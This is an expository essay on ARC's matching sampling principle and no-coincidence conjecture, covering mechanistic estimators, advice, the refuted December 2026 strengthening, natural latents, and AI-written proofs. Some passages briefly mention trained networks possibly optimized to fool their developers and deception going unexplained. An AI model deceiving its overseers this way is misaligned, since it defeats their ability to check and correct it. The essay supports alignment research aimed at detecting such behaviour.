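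A mechanistic estimator can still use randomness. The same post gives the example of estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where those with an even number of prime factors count as +1 and the rest as −1. One could factor 1,000 random numbers from this range and find, say, 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, for a total of +40. Sampling divides the total by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. The mechanistic estimator assumes heuristically that the two cases are equally common and that one number's value carries no information about another's, so it divides the total by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. Both methods factor the same random numbers, but only sampling treats them as representative. If the heuristic assumption were wrong, ARC would expect some advice to point out the structure responsible.

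A mechanistic estimate can be poor. For a model that has to choose among ten numbers, Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* counts a guess of 10% accuracy as a crude mechanistic estimate. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs more evenly than chance would, are often more accurate than random sampling, but Hilton and colleagues do not count them as mechanistic. Their stronger conjecture, since refuted, was partly an attempt to replace the informal term "mechanistic" with a measurable advantage over sampling. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's problem, requires only an estimator that "feels pretty different from sampling" and suggests judging borderline cases by whether they help with the tasks ARC cares about.

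ARC's researchers say their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide their work. Critics can still complain that the MSP is hard to refute, because finding a network that no known mechanistic method handles doesn't show that no such method exists, and because which methods count as mechanistic is partly a matter of judgment.

### How advice corrects an estimate

The simplest mechanistic method is mean propagation. It goes through a circuit gate by gate and estimates how often each gate outputs 1, treating the gate's inputs as independent. ARC applies it to the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), with each input equal to 1 half the time. Each inner AND outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so mean propagation gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the whole circuit. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1.

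Mean propagation gives the wrong answer here because x₂ feeds both inner gates, which makes them agree more often than independent gates would. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The covariance here is the average of x₁ times the average of x₃ times the variance of x₂, or 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate of 1/16 gives 1/8.

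Useful advice for this circuit would be to track the covariance of the two inner gates, though in such a small circuit the estimator could track every covariance without advice. A circuit with 8,000 gates has about 32 million pairs of gates, and the estimator may not have time to track them all. ARC suggests that advice could then list the pairs worth tracking, or identify an important correlation among three quantities.

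Another of ARC's examples is a circuit with 100 input bits. Mean propagation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, and the gap is too large to be chance if all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs matter. Sampling can detect the gap with about 10,000 runs. The gap could arise because some gates share inputs, as in the small circuit, or because only the first 10 bits affect the output. Those bits have only 1,024 settings, and if a coin flip decided the output for each, 49% ones would be unremarkable.

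In the second case, the advice only has to identify the 10 relevant bits and can leave out the 49%, which has no further explanation. The estimator runs the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings and gets the exact average, whereas 1,024 random samples would leave a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points. As this example shows, ARC uses advice to describe the structure and the estimator's running time to handle whatever is effectively random.

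### From all networks to all training procedures

The MSP for all networks guarantees only that good advice exists. A developer with a trained model needs to find that advice, and searching through all strings of the permitted length would take far too long. ARC therefore has a second version, which it calls "train and explain".

This version treats training as an algorithm T that turns a random seed s into weights. The seed fixes the network's initial weights and the random choices of training data. The conjecture is that every architecture has a single estimator that works for every training algorithm T, given advice from an explaining algorithm E. E can depend on T, computes the advice from the same seed, and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. For every tolerance, the estimator must meet the same three conditions as before, except that the error bound now holds on average over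 random seeds as well as random contexts.

Because E receives the same seed as T, it can follow all of training. ARC imagines E updating the advice at each step, as training adds structure to the weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and updating the advice after a training step as the inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder. E may also need to follow training because the finished weights could be obfuscated. If the explanation costs as much as the training, the developer would pay twice as much in total, which ARC regards as a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

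The MSP for all networks is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power. For any fixed estimator, an unlimited T can search through every setting of the weights and output the one on which the estimator does worst. It can do this whatever the seed, so averaging over seeds changes nothing. An unlimited E can search through every permitted advice string and output the most helpful one. The estimator succeeds against this pair only if the worst weights have good advice, which means that all weights do. Conversely, if all weights have good advice, an unlimited E can run any T and find good advice for the resulting weights by brute force. The advice must still be limited in length, because otherwise an unlimited E could write out the answer for every context.

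Limiting T to realistic amounts of computation makes the conjecture easier because the estimator no longer has to handle weights that only an infeasible search could find, and is allowed to fail on rare seeds. But it also makes the conjecture harder, because E now has to find the advice quickly. A proof for all networks would therefore not prove the version for realistic training.

The new version is still a worst-case statement, because the training algorithm T can be anything from ordinary gradient descent to a program written to produce networks that are hard to analyze. The order of the quantifiers also lets the explainer E depend on T in an arbitrary way. A proof that each T has a suitable E might not show a developer how to construct the E for a particular training run.

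The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied an average-case version most, because it needs no advice. In this version, the random weights are part of the context and θ is empty. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies it to several problems.

| Version of the MSP | Source of the weights | Source of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | A random draw | None needed |
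| All networks | Any choice, including the worst | Any short string, however hard to find |
| Train and explain | Any training algorithm, on average over its seeds | An explainer about as fast as the training algorithm |

None of the versions requires the estimator to check its advice, whereas the verifier in the computational no-coincidence conjecture has to reject most random circuits whatever advice comes with them. ARC argues that checking is unnecessary when the explainer is part of the developer's own training process, because the conjecture already guarantees accuracy on average over seeds. Checking might also be impossible for unlucky parameters, which a training process picked out by trying many candidates. A version with checkable advice would have to multiply the estimator's allowed time by the length of θ. That factor is already in the hundreds of thousands for ARC's small test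 network, which has 327,680 weights, and ARC doubts that allowing so much extra time would be practical.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) include access to the training process in their summary of the conjecture. They call the conjecture bold, and note that it would make it possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

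Paul Christiano, who rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026, separates two bets behind ARC's plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so that if gradient descent can find a network, a similar search can find its explanation. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

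### Does matching lead to beating?

A developer who could only match random sampling would gain little. Suppose the developer has time for a billion runs to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, which is 10⁻¹⁸. The typical sampling error is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, roughly 30,000 times the probability. Under the MSP, a mechanistic estimator may have the same error, so 0, 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻¹⁴ would all be acceptable answers. A tolerance small enough to force the estimate close to the truth would raise the time limit to about 10¹⁸ runs, which is what brute force needs.

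The same problem affects any sufficiently rare event. Guessing zero can be more accurate than sampling, as with the lock in *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*. For k runs, Wu and colleagues put the threshold at a probability of 1/k, below which matching sampling is a very weak requirement.

ARC is aware that its plan requires an estimator to outperform sampling, not just match it. It expects a mechanistic estimator that is never worse than sampling to be much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. ARC presents this as a hope, and the MSP doesn't imply it. Sampling trivially matches itself and gains nothing from structure, so any advantage has to come from the estimator being mechanistic.

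The circuit with 10 relevant bits shows why the hope is reasonable. Suppose the estimator has time to check only k of the N = 1,024 settings and guesses that half of the others give 1. If the outputs are like coin flips, its mean squared error is k(N − k)/N² times that of sampling with k runs. This ratio is 25% for k = 512, so the typical error is 1.1 percentage points instead of 2.2. The ratio is 9% for k = 100 and 1% for k = 10. The estimator's advantage is smallest when the budget covers about half of the effectively random part, and ARC cites such budgets as its reason for promising only to match sampling in general. With a much smaller budget, the estimator does well because close to half of the unchecked settings do give 1.

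The calculation assumes that the advice is complete. Suppose the circuit outputs 1 on 60% of the settings, for a reason that the advice omits. After 100 checks, the estimator still guesses 50% for the remaining 924 settings and is off by about 9 points, while random sampling with 100 runs is typically off by 5 points. Random sampling works equally well whether or not anyone understands the network, but a mechanistic estimator has to make up for any structure its advice omits.

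Whether matching sampling leads to beating it therefore depends on how much of a trained network's behavior an explanation of limited size can capture. The evidence so far comes mostly from networks without learned structure. Wu and colleagues' estimator beat sampling by a wider margin as events became rarer, up to a point, but its guarantees cover only networks with random weights.

Some of ARC's statements go further than the MSP. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a bold conjecture that, on all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with computing time than the best empirical method does. This conjecture is close to the refuted strengthening of the MSP, although the counterexample does not refute the MSP itself.

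### The 2026 revision

ARC's earlier picture used a single estimator that took an argument π for one quantity and returned one estimate. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, by a former ARC researcher, criticized this picture. Some facts about a network seem to have no explanation, and an explanation of limited size can't cover everything, so there must be some way to choose which facts are worth explaining. At the time, ARC thought that an explanation might treat even a fact like "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute regularity. It was then unclear why an explanation shouldn't treat "the model tells the truth" the same way. If it did, deception would be left unexplained.

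In a 2026 reply to that post, ARC replaced the single estimator with a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, m is the computing budget, and π is an explanation. If X is random, π can be empty and the estimate should still be accurate for the budget. If X comes from a structured network, π explains the network's structure. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters that helps answer random questions about the network.

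The revision mostly removes the need to choose what to explain. The advice describes the network as a whole and leaves the endless unstructured details to the estimator, which handles more of them as m grows. ARC no longer accepts that a purely computational system can have inexplicable regularities. For instance, it should be possible to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a chess network's chance of beating a given opponent, and more accurately than by playing a set of games. ARC describes the new position as bolder and easier to falsify. A failure in a setting like this can't be attributed to an inexplicable fact about the world.

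One explanation is not enough for every question. If someone picks a very specific question that takes n bits to state, ARC allows that the estimator may need another n bits of advice. For a question of a few thousand bits, this is negligible compared with a trillion parameters. But it differs from the case of random contexts, and the difference matters for safety because ARC's training plan searches for input distributions on which the model behaves badly, and the questions this search produces are not random.

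Reasoning about a network cannot reveal facts about real data, such as how often users ask for homework help. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to learn such facts from samples while keeping the analysis of the network mechanistic. It justifies this difference by arguing that training has optimized the network's weights to look good, and possibly to fool its developers, whereas the parameters of the real-world data have not been optimized this way unless someone has poisoned the data. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. The estimator infers the mean from the samples and then calculates the network's average output over the whole curve. Its squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, as it is when one runs the network on each sample, but is smaller by a constant factor. ARC has spent very little time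 on harder versions of this problem, though it now sees them as a series of bounded technical questions.

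## Whether the conjectures are likely to be false

The computational no-coincidence conjecture covers every reversible circuit with property P, and the matching sampling principle (MSP) covers every setting of every network's weights. A single exception would refute either one. Critics expect an exception among so many objects, perhaps one that exists purely by luck. ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the no-coincidence conjecture is false.

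A reader of Neyman's post gave a general argument for expecting exceptions. Some mathematical patterns hold for a huge number of cases and then break. For example, for every x that anyone has checked, there are fewer primes below x than a standard formula predicts. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count eventually exceeds the prediction, probably first near 10^316. Other statements are true but have only astronomically long proofs. The reader thought it would be an enormous coincidence if no statement had both features. ARC replied that a heuristic argument is enough to count as a reason, even without a proof.

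### Counting the circuits

Under Hilton's rule, a coincidence needs a reason only if it is so improbable that we wouldn't expect it even once among all the candidates. We can check this for the circuits in Neyman's recipe by comparing the number of circuits with the chance, about e^(−2^n), that a circuit has property P by luck.

A circuit has n² layers. In each layer, there are (3n)! ways to connect the wires to the gates and 40,320ⁿ ways to choose the gates. For n = 16, this gives about 10^34,504 descriptions of circuits. If each has a one in 10^28,462 chance of describing an exception, luck would seem to produce about 10^6,042 exceptions.

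But many of those descriptions are of the same circuit. The circuit stays the same if we list a layer's gates in another order, or if we relabel the three wires of a gate and adjust the gate to match. Each layer therefore has 6ⁿ × n! equivalent descriptions. Either all of them have property P or none do, so they should be counted only once. Without the duplicates there are about 10^27,907 circuits, and the expected number with property P by chance is 10^−555.

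| n | Descriptions | Distinct circuits | Chance of P by luck | Expected lucky circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^7,848 | 10^6,414 | 10^−445 | 10^5,969 |
| 15 | 10^28,161 | 10^22,809 | 10^−14,231 | 10^8,578 |
| 16 | 10^34,504 | 10^27,907 | 10^−28,462 | 10^−555 |
| 20 | 10^69,612 | 10^56,033 | 10^−455,391 | 10^−399,358 |

The last column is too high because some distinct circuits still compute the same permutation. A generous correction for this leaves more than 10^2,000 lucky circuits at n = 15, but there should be none from n = 16 on.

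The lucky circuits at small sizes do not count against the conjecture. For n = 15, about a billion inputs end in 15 zeros, and a verifier can try them all. This takes a fixed amount of computation, so the verifier can still run in polynomial time.

The conjecture also covers circuits much deeper than Neyman's recipe produces, and there are more of those. At n = 20, however, circuits need over 3,000 layers instead of 400 before there are enough of them for exceptions to arise by chance. In general, chance produces exceptions only when the number of gates, s, is roughly as large as 2ⁿ. Trying all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs on such a circuit takes about s³ time, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in the size of the circuit, so the verifier has time to check every input whenever the circuit is large enough for chance to produce exceptions.

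The estimate assumes that circuits act like independent random permutations. This assumption is stronger than the standard conjecture, which concerns only efficient tests, and nobody has an efficient test for property P. The bit-flipping circuits show that the assumption is false if taken literally, so the estimate can describe only circuits without relevant structure.

The count therefore shows that exceptions by pure luck are very unlikely, but it does not cover circuits that have property P through a combination of structure and luck. A circuit that leaves n wires idle has property P about 37% of the time, and the verifier handles this case by accepting all such circuits. A counterexample would be a family of circuits with partial structure that makes property P likely enough for some of them to have it by chance, but that no short advice can reveal to a fast verifier. Nobody has found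 such a family, but ARC does not expect anyone to prove that there are no lucky circuits. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman gives this as the reason for suspecting that the conjecture is independent of the standard axioms.

### Unlucky parameters

Luck is a greater threat to the MSP, because a much milder coincidence is enough to violate it. A mechanistic estimator violates the principle if it is clearly less accurate than random sampling with the same budget.

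The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers an extreme case, an architecture in which every setting of θ gives an unrelated random function. Suppose that θ is 1,000 bits long and that each function reads 30 bits and outputs 0 or 1. The share of inputs on which a function outputs 1 is typically close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.0015 percentage points. The most extreme of N draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from the mean. With N = 2^|θ|, where |θ| is the length of θ in bits, this is √(2 ln 2 · |θ|), or about 37 standard deviations for the 2^1000 functions here. The most extreme function therefore outputs 1 on about 50.057% or 49.943% of its inputs, and this deviation comes only from the number of functions.

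An estimator based only on the fact that the function is random will output 50% and be off by 0.057 percentage points. Sampling needs about 775,000 runs to match that, and with 10 million runs its typical error is 0.016 percentage points. The estimator is also allowed 10 million runs, but they cover less than 1% of the billion possible inputs. Because it must not treat those runs as representative, its error hardly changes, and sampling is more accurate.

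Averaging over contexts helps only partly. If a function behaved independently in each of a huge number of contexts, no setting of θ could be unlucky in most of them. But the MSP covers every architecture, including those that ignore the context.

ARC's preferred answer is to trust advice that θ is unlucky, since an explainer that watched the training could know this. For the MSP over all networks, ARC imagines that an omniscient oracle picked the worst θ, and allows the advice to include that too.

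The alternative uses verifiable advice and gives the estimator |θ| times as much running time. In the example, this is almost exactly the extra time the estimator needs. Sampling becomes more accurate than guessing 50% at about 775,000 runs. A thousand times the original number of runs would cover 72% of the inputs, and with more than 1.07 million runs, the estimator can check every input.

Trusting the advice protects the MSP from counterexamples that arise by luck, but it weakens the distinction between explaining an average and reporting it. The advice was supposed to leave out accidental facts, which the algorithm would have to find as it ran, but it may now include such a fact if a selection process produced it. In the worst-case version, the selection process is imaginary, so a critic could object that any network that appears to violate the MSP might be dismissed as unlucky. The MSP's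 other limits on advice would still prevent the advice from listing the answers.

ARC also hopes to treat exceptional weights as typical draws from some other distribution. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this as turning worst-case instances of the MSP into average-case ones. A counting argument gives this some support. If only one weight setting in 2ᵏ has a strange property, its position in a list of all the settings with that property takes about k fewer bits to write down than the setting itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set, has an especially short description, consisting of the rules of some board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed.

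A short description of θ can take too long to unpack. For example, "the θ whose function is furthest from 50%" is very short, but finding that θ would mean examining 2^1000 functions. One approach in *Competing with sampling* uses only compressed descriptions that unpack in time proportional to the length of θ. Unlucky weights presumably have no such description, so an estimator built this way would treat them as ordinary and give wrong estimates for them. ARC currently guesses that advice should be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

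The MSP also requires more than matching plain random sampling. A cleverer randomized method might estimate a network's average with much less variance. That method is itself a computation on random bits, so it counts as an architecture, and the MSP requires a mechanistic estimator that matches it too. ARC accepts that mechanistic estimators should therefore beat every sampling method. It argues that the more sophisticated methods gain their accuracy by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimator can also exploit. Any clever randomized algorithm is therefore a possible source of exceptions to the MSP.

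### The conjecture that failed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported that a strengthened MSP had been refuted. Under this conjecture, some mechanistic estimator always has strictly lower cumulative squared error than random sampling. In its simplest form, cumulative squared error is the sum of an estimator's mean squared errors with budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on.

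With m runs, sampling has a mean squared error of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the output. Its cumulative error is therefore σ² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). This sum grows without limit, passing 14 after a million terms and 21 after a billion. For the total to be finite, an estimator's error must shrink faster than 1/m. An error of σ²/(m (ln m)²) would be small enough, but σ²/(m ln m) would not. Hilton and colleagues describe the required improvement as a logarithmic speedup.

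The circuit with 10 relevant input bits shows why ARC thought such a speedup might always be possible. An estimator that checks m of the 1,024 settings and uses a guess for the rest has a mean squared error of σ²(1,024 − m)/1,024². Summed over all budgets, this error is about σ²/2, because it is zero once every setting has been checked. By then, sampling has a cumulative error of 7.5σ², which continues to rise. Each check determines one independent part of the answer, and ARC hoped to find similar independent parts in other computations.

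It succeeded in several cases:

- The first was the share of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula, a list of conditions that each involve k true-or-false variables. A random three-variable condition rules out one assignment in eight, so with 50 conditions a first guess is (7/8)⁵⁰, or 0.13%.
- ARC also achieved the speedup for contractions of random tensors. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, and contracting tensors generalizes matrix multiplication.
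- For a chain of linear operations, ARC could estimate the covariance of the output in the worst case, whatever the operations are.

For the formulas, the estimator uses a method from *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. It adds the conditions one at a time and keeps a simplified description of which assignments satisfy those added so far. It uses the distribution of the remaining conditions to work out which parts of the description are likely to matter later, and drops the rest.

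ARC had worked on the conjecture for about six months and was about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration between the two organizations. ARC verified the counterexample with the proof checker Lean.

According to a summary that GPT-6 Astra wrote from the model's output, the counterexample is a computation with B layers of random tables. Each table maps each of B states to a random state. The input determines the starting state and which table is used in each layer, and the output is one of two values, depending on which half of the states the computation ends in. The first layer has an astronomical number of tables, each used by a small share of the inputs, and the last layer has a single table used by all inputs.

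Following a path normally takes B lookups, which is about a million for B = 2²⁰. The construction includes a shortcut that precomputes stretches of path starting from one fixed state at every layer, follows the input's path until it meets a stored stretch, and jumps to the end of that stretch. The jump doesn't change where the path ends, because two paths that reach the same state and use the same tables stay together from then on. This takes on the order of B^(4/5) steps, or about 65,000 for B = 2²⁰, and for large B it almost never fails. The encoding of the tables lets one block of random bits serve an entry in every layer at once, so the precomputation takes little compute. Sampling therefore takes much less compute than the number of layers suggests, and no estimator can achieve the conjectured advantage over it.

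The version of the conjecture that the model disproved outright, "random oracle error sum", counts only an estimator's lookups of random values and ignores all its other computation. The main conjecture is about ordinary computing time, and Hilton and colleagues call it "very likely false". A real program would have to generate the random-looking tables with code, and an estimator might find a pattern in the code that the lookups do not reveal. Ruling this out may require assuming that some computational problem is hard.

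Hilton and colleagues are confident that the counterexample is a fundamental obstacle and doesn't exploit a loophole in the wording, but they regard it as only a small reason to doubt the MSP. The MSP requires a mechanistic estimator to keep up with sampling, and it can still do so on a computation where nothing beats sampling by a growing factor. They think the refutation counts more against the hopes of replacing the word "mechanistic" with a simple formal property and of building estimators out of independent contributions.

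Their reasoning about the MSP is logically sound. But ARC had positive results for three quite different kinds of computation, one of them in the worst case, and the general conjecture was still false. This suggests that successes on particular problems are weak evidence for a universal claim. ARC's methods for random products have mostly worked where the problem has a lot of symmetry, whereas the counterexample is intricate. The successes that support the MSP come largely from similar problems. Even among these, ARC's method for the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones falls short of sampling by more than logarithmic factors.

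The refuted conjecture was average-case over instances, since the tables in the counterexample are random and an estimator could fail on rare ones. It was universal only over kinds of computation, but that was enough to make it false. Restricting a conjecture to random instances therefore protects it from refutation less than one might expect.

The average-case MSP has the same form, and it can be demanding even in a special case. Suppose the random context is the code of a program that runs for at most a million steps, with no advice. Every program has some chance of being drawn, perhaps 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for one that is 100 bits long. The estimator can ignore that program while its budget is small, but once the budget is well beyond 2¹⁰⁰ runs, an error on it would violate the bound on the average. As the budget grows, the estimator must therefore converge to the right answer for every program, and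 ARC expects that it would have to search systematically for structure by itself. ARC calls this an "arguably bold" statement.

### Natural latents, a conjecture that turned out to be true

Universal conjectures in alignment can also survive attempts to refute them. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two agents with different internal models, such as a person and an AI system, can translate their concepts into each other's terms. Their main tool is the natural latent, a hidden variable Λ given which two observed variables X and Y are nearly independent. Either X or Y alone must also give almost all the information about Λ that both give together.

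If X and Y are each 500 rolls of the same biased die, the die's bias is approximately a natural latent, but the rolls do not determine it exactly because they leave its later decimal places uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent stochastic. A natural latent is deterministic if X and Y each nearly determine it on their own. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any two variables with a stochastic natural latent also have a deterministic one whose error is larger by at most a constant factor. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

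Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced their own proof and closed the bounty. They expected the result to be foundational for basically all of their later work on natural latents. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through the proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw. The proof assumed that replacing the latent with a resampled copy could increase the error only by a small factor. Harwood and Gillen found counterexamples, which Lorell helped strengthen to show that the increase has no limit. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, admitted the mistake and proved a similar step for a different measure of error.

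The conjecture could still be true, since only its proof had failed. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report months of part-time attempts to prove or refute it. In the worst case they found, which used variables with two values each, the deterministic error was about 1.82 times the stochastic error. Tens of hours of automated searching, including over variables with three values, found nothing worse. They called this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but warned that larger variables are hard to search because the optimizer gets stuck.

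In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell posted a new proof, checked in Lean, that the deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic error. Contributors have since reduced the factor to 96. The best possible factor is at least 1.948, so some cases are worse than those the searches had found, but no case violates the conjecture.

A stronger version of the conjecture is false. It required the deterministic latent to make X and Y at least as independent as the stochastic one does, and allowed only the other errors to grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in which X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of X that is occasionally wrong. The stochastic latent reveals X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This makes X and Y slightly more independent than a latent that is always blank, so the requirement rules out the blank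 latent. Every other deterministic latent has at least 100 times the stochastic latent's remaining error, and this factor grows without bound as X is revealed less often. If the independence requirement is loosened by any fixed amount, the counterexample no longer works once X is revealed rarely enough, because the blank latent then meets the requirement.

Two conjectures are too few to estimate a base rate, but their details are informative. The versions that failed required a strict advantage over sampling or an exact comparison between two latents, while the version Lorell proved allows a constant factor. The MSP is more like the proved version in that it allows a constant factor in running time, but it allows no similar slack in how fast the error must fall as the budget grows.

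Both outcomes were also clear because the statements were exact enough for a proof checker. By contrast, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* targets an informal conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about using the length of proofs to decide what would follow if a false statement were true. The counterexample relies on an intuition that one statement is not "really" a consequence of another, so the post also has to justify that intuition. A supposed counterexample to the MSP could face the same difficulty over the word "mechanistic".

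## Whether the conjectures can be proved

Critics also object that the conjectures are too strong to prove. But a statement can be true even if it has no proof, and people may not need one. For example, mathematicians are nearly certain that π is normal, and they lose little by not having a proof.

### Proving a lack of structure

Proving that π is normal would require ruling out every possible pattern in its digits, including patterns nobody has thought of. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* lists other facts that seem to hold only because nothing interferes with them. One is the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1, you always reach 1. Natural generalizations of it are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Nobody can prove that the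 outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions look random, either.

The same difficulty affects proofs about neural networks. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer on a simple algorithmic task and wrote several proofs, each giving a lower bound on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every input and gives the exact accuracy. The shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs that use the network's structure fall in between, and the bound gets looser as the proof gets shorter.

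The bounds loosen because a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior being studied. Suppose that 10,000 small interactions can each move an output by 0.001 in either direction. If their signs are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.1. A proof that cannot establish independence must allow for a total of 10. With a million interactions, the typical total is 1 and the provable limit is 1,000, so the gap grows with the network. ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

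ARC's alternative to proof is a heuristic explanation. Such an explanation assumes that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, so it can change when someone points out more. ARC wrote one for the same small transformer. It approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds.

Without a proof, researchers need another way to tell when an explanation is complete. ARC proposes counting surprise in bits, where an event with probability 1/2 has one bit. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs 1 in all 256 cases, which is 256 bits of surprise without an explanation. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs 1 three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half explains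 all the outputs, leaving only the 23 bits for the explanation itself. If the total roughly matches the amount of selection used to produce the circuit, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

### Independence from the standard axioms

ARC's no-coincidence conjecture may have no proof. Almost all of mathematics follows from a list of axioms called ZFC, and a statement is independent of ZFC if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman writes that the conjecture is probably independent of ZFC if it is true, because ruling out every lucky circuit seems impossible.

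Neyman still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. Computer scientists already treat hash functions this way.

If the conjecture is stated for a specific verifier with exact limits on its advice, a proof that it is independent of ZFC would also show that it is true, because it would show that ZFC cannot refute it. For each circuit size, a finite but extremely long computation can check both of the conjecture's conditions. If the verifier failed at some size, that computation would find the failure, and its record would be a refutation in ZFC. This argument does not extend to the full conjecture, which says only that some verifier works, because no finite computation can rule out all the candidates.

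### What a refutation would imply

The conjecture is also hard to disprove, at least in De Bona's weak form, in which only random circuits without property P count toward the 99%. If NP = coNP, every circuit with property P has a short certificate that a verifier can check, which would make the weak form true. Disproving the weak form would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP.

A disproof of the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, by a standard theorem stated in the course notes *Relationships among Classes*. Swapping the yes and no answers of a fast algorithm gives another fast algorithm, so the swap leaves the class P unchanged. If P and NP were equal, the swap would leave NP unchanged too, which is what NP = coNP means. As De Bona observes, the conjecture should therefore be rather hard to disprove.

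The conjecture's original wording leaves one other way to refute it, which is to show that more than 1% of random circuits have property P. The verifier would then have to accept too many circuits, and the conjecture would fail whether or not NP equals coNP.

A proof that P ≠ NP would leave ARC's conjecture open. So would a proof that NP ≠ coNP, because it would rule out only a verifier that makes no mistakes.

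A reader of Neyman's post also noticed that a critic cannot refute the conjecture by describing an infinite family of circuits and proving that every member has property P. A verifier could accept that proof as advice, with small changes for each circuit. ARC replied that this excludes only constructive refutations. A critic might still show that every verifier misses some circuit without being able to identify that circuit.

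P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), so nobody had refuted the weak form by then. Critics could more realistically aim for a conditional refutation, which would start from NP ≠ coNP or some stronger unproved assumption. Most complexity theorists would find that persuasive if they believed the assumption.

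### AI-written proofs

Until recently, judgments that a conjecture was too hard to prove seldom changed. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that many simple approximation methods are the best possible. For example, a simple method can quickly find a set of points in a network that touches every link and is at most twice as large as necessary. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a set at most 1.99 times as large as necessary is NP-hard.

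A month later, AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial in true-or-false variables stays between 0 and 1 and varies by a reasonable amount, at least one variable has substantial influence on its value. This is a worst-case statement with much the same form as ARC's, in which every object with a certain property also has a certain kind of structure.

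On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The permanent of a table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products, which makes it easy to compute. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but a standard method finds the determinant in a few thousand steps.

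VP ≠ VNP means that no such shortcut exists for computing the permanent using only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. It does not show that the growth is exponential, although the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps for an n × n table. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

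Two prominent complexity theorists both believe that P ≠ NP, but these results have divided them over how close a proof is. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related hypothesis, then raised it after the VP ≠ VNP result. The next day OpenAI posted a proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). Aaronson had never expected any such lower bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far.

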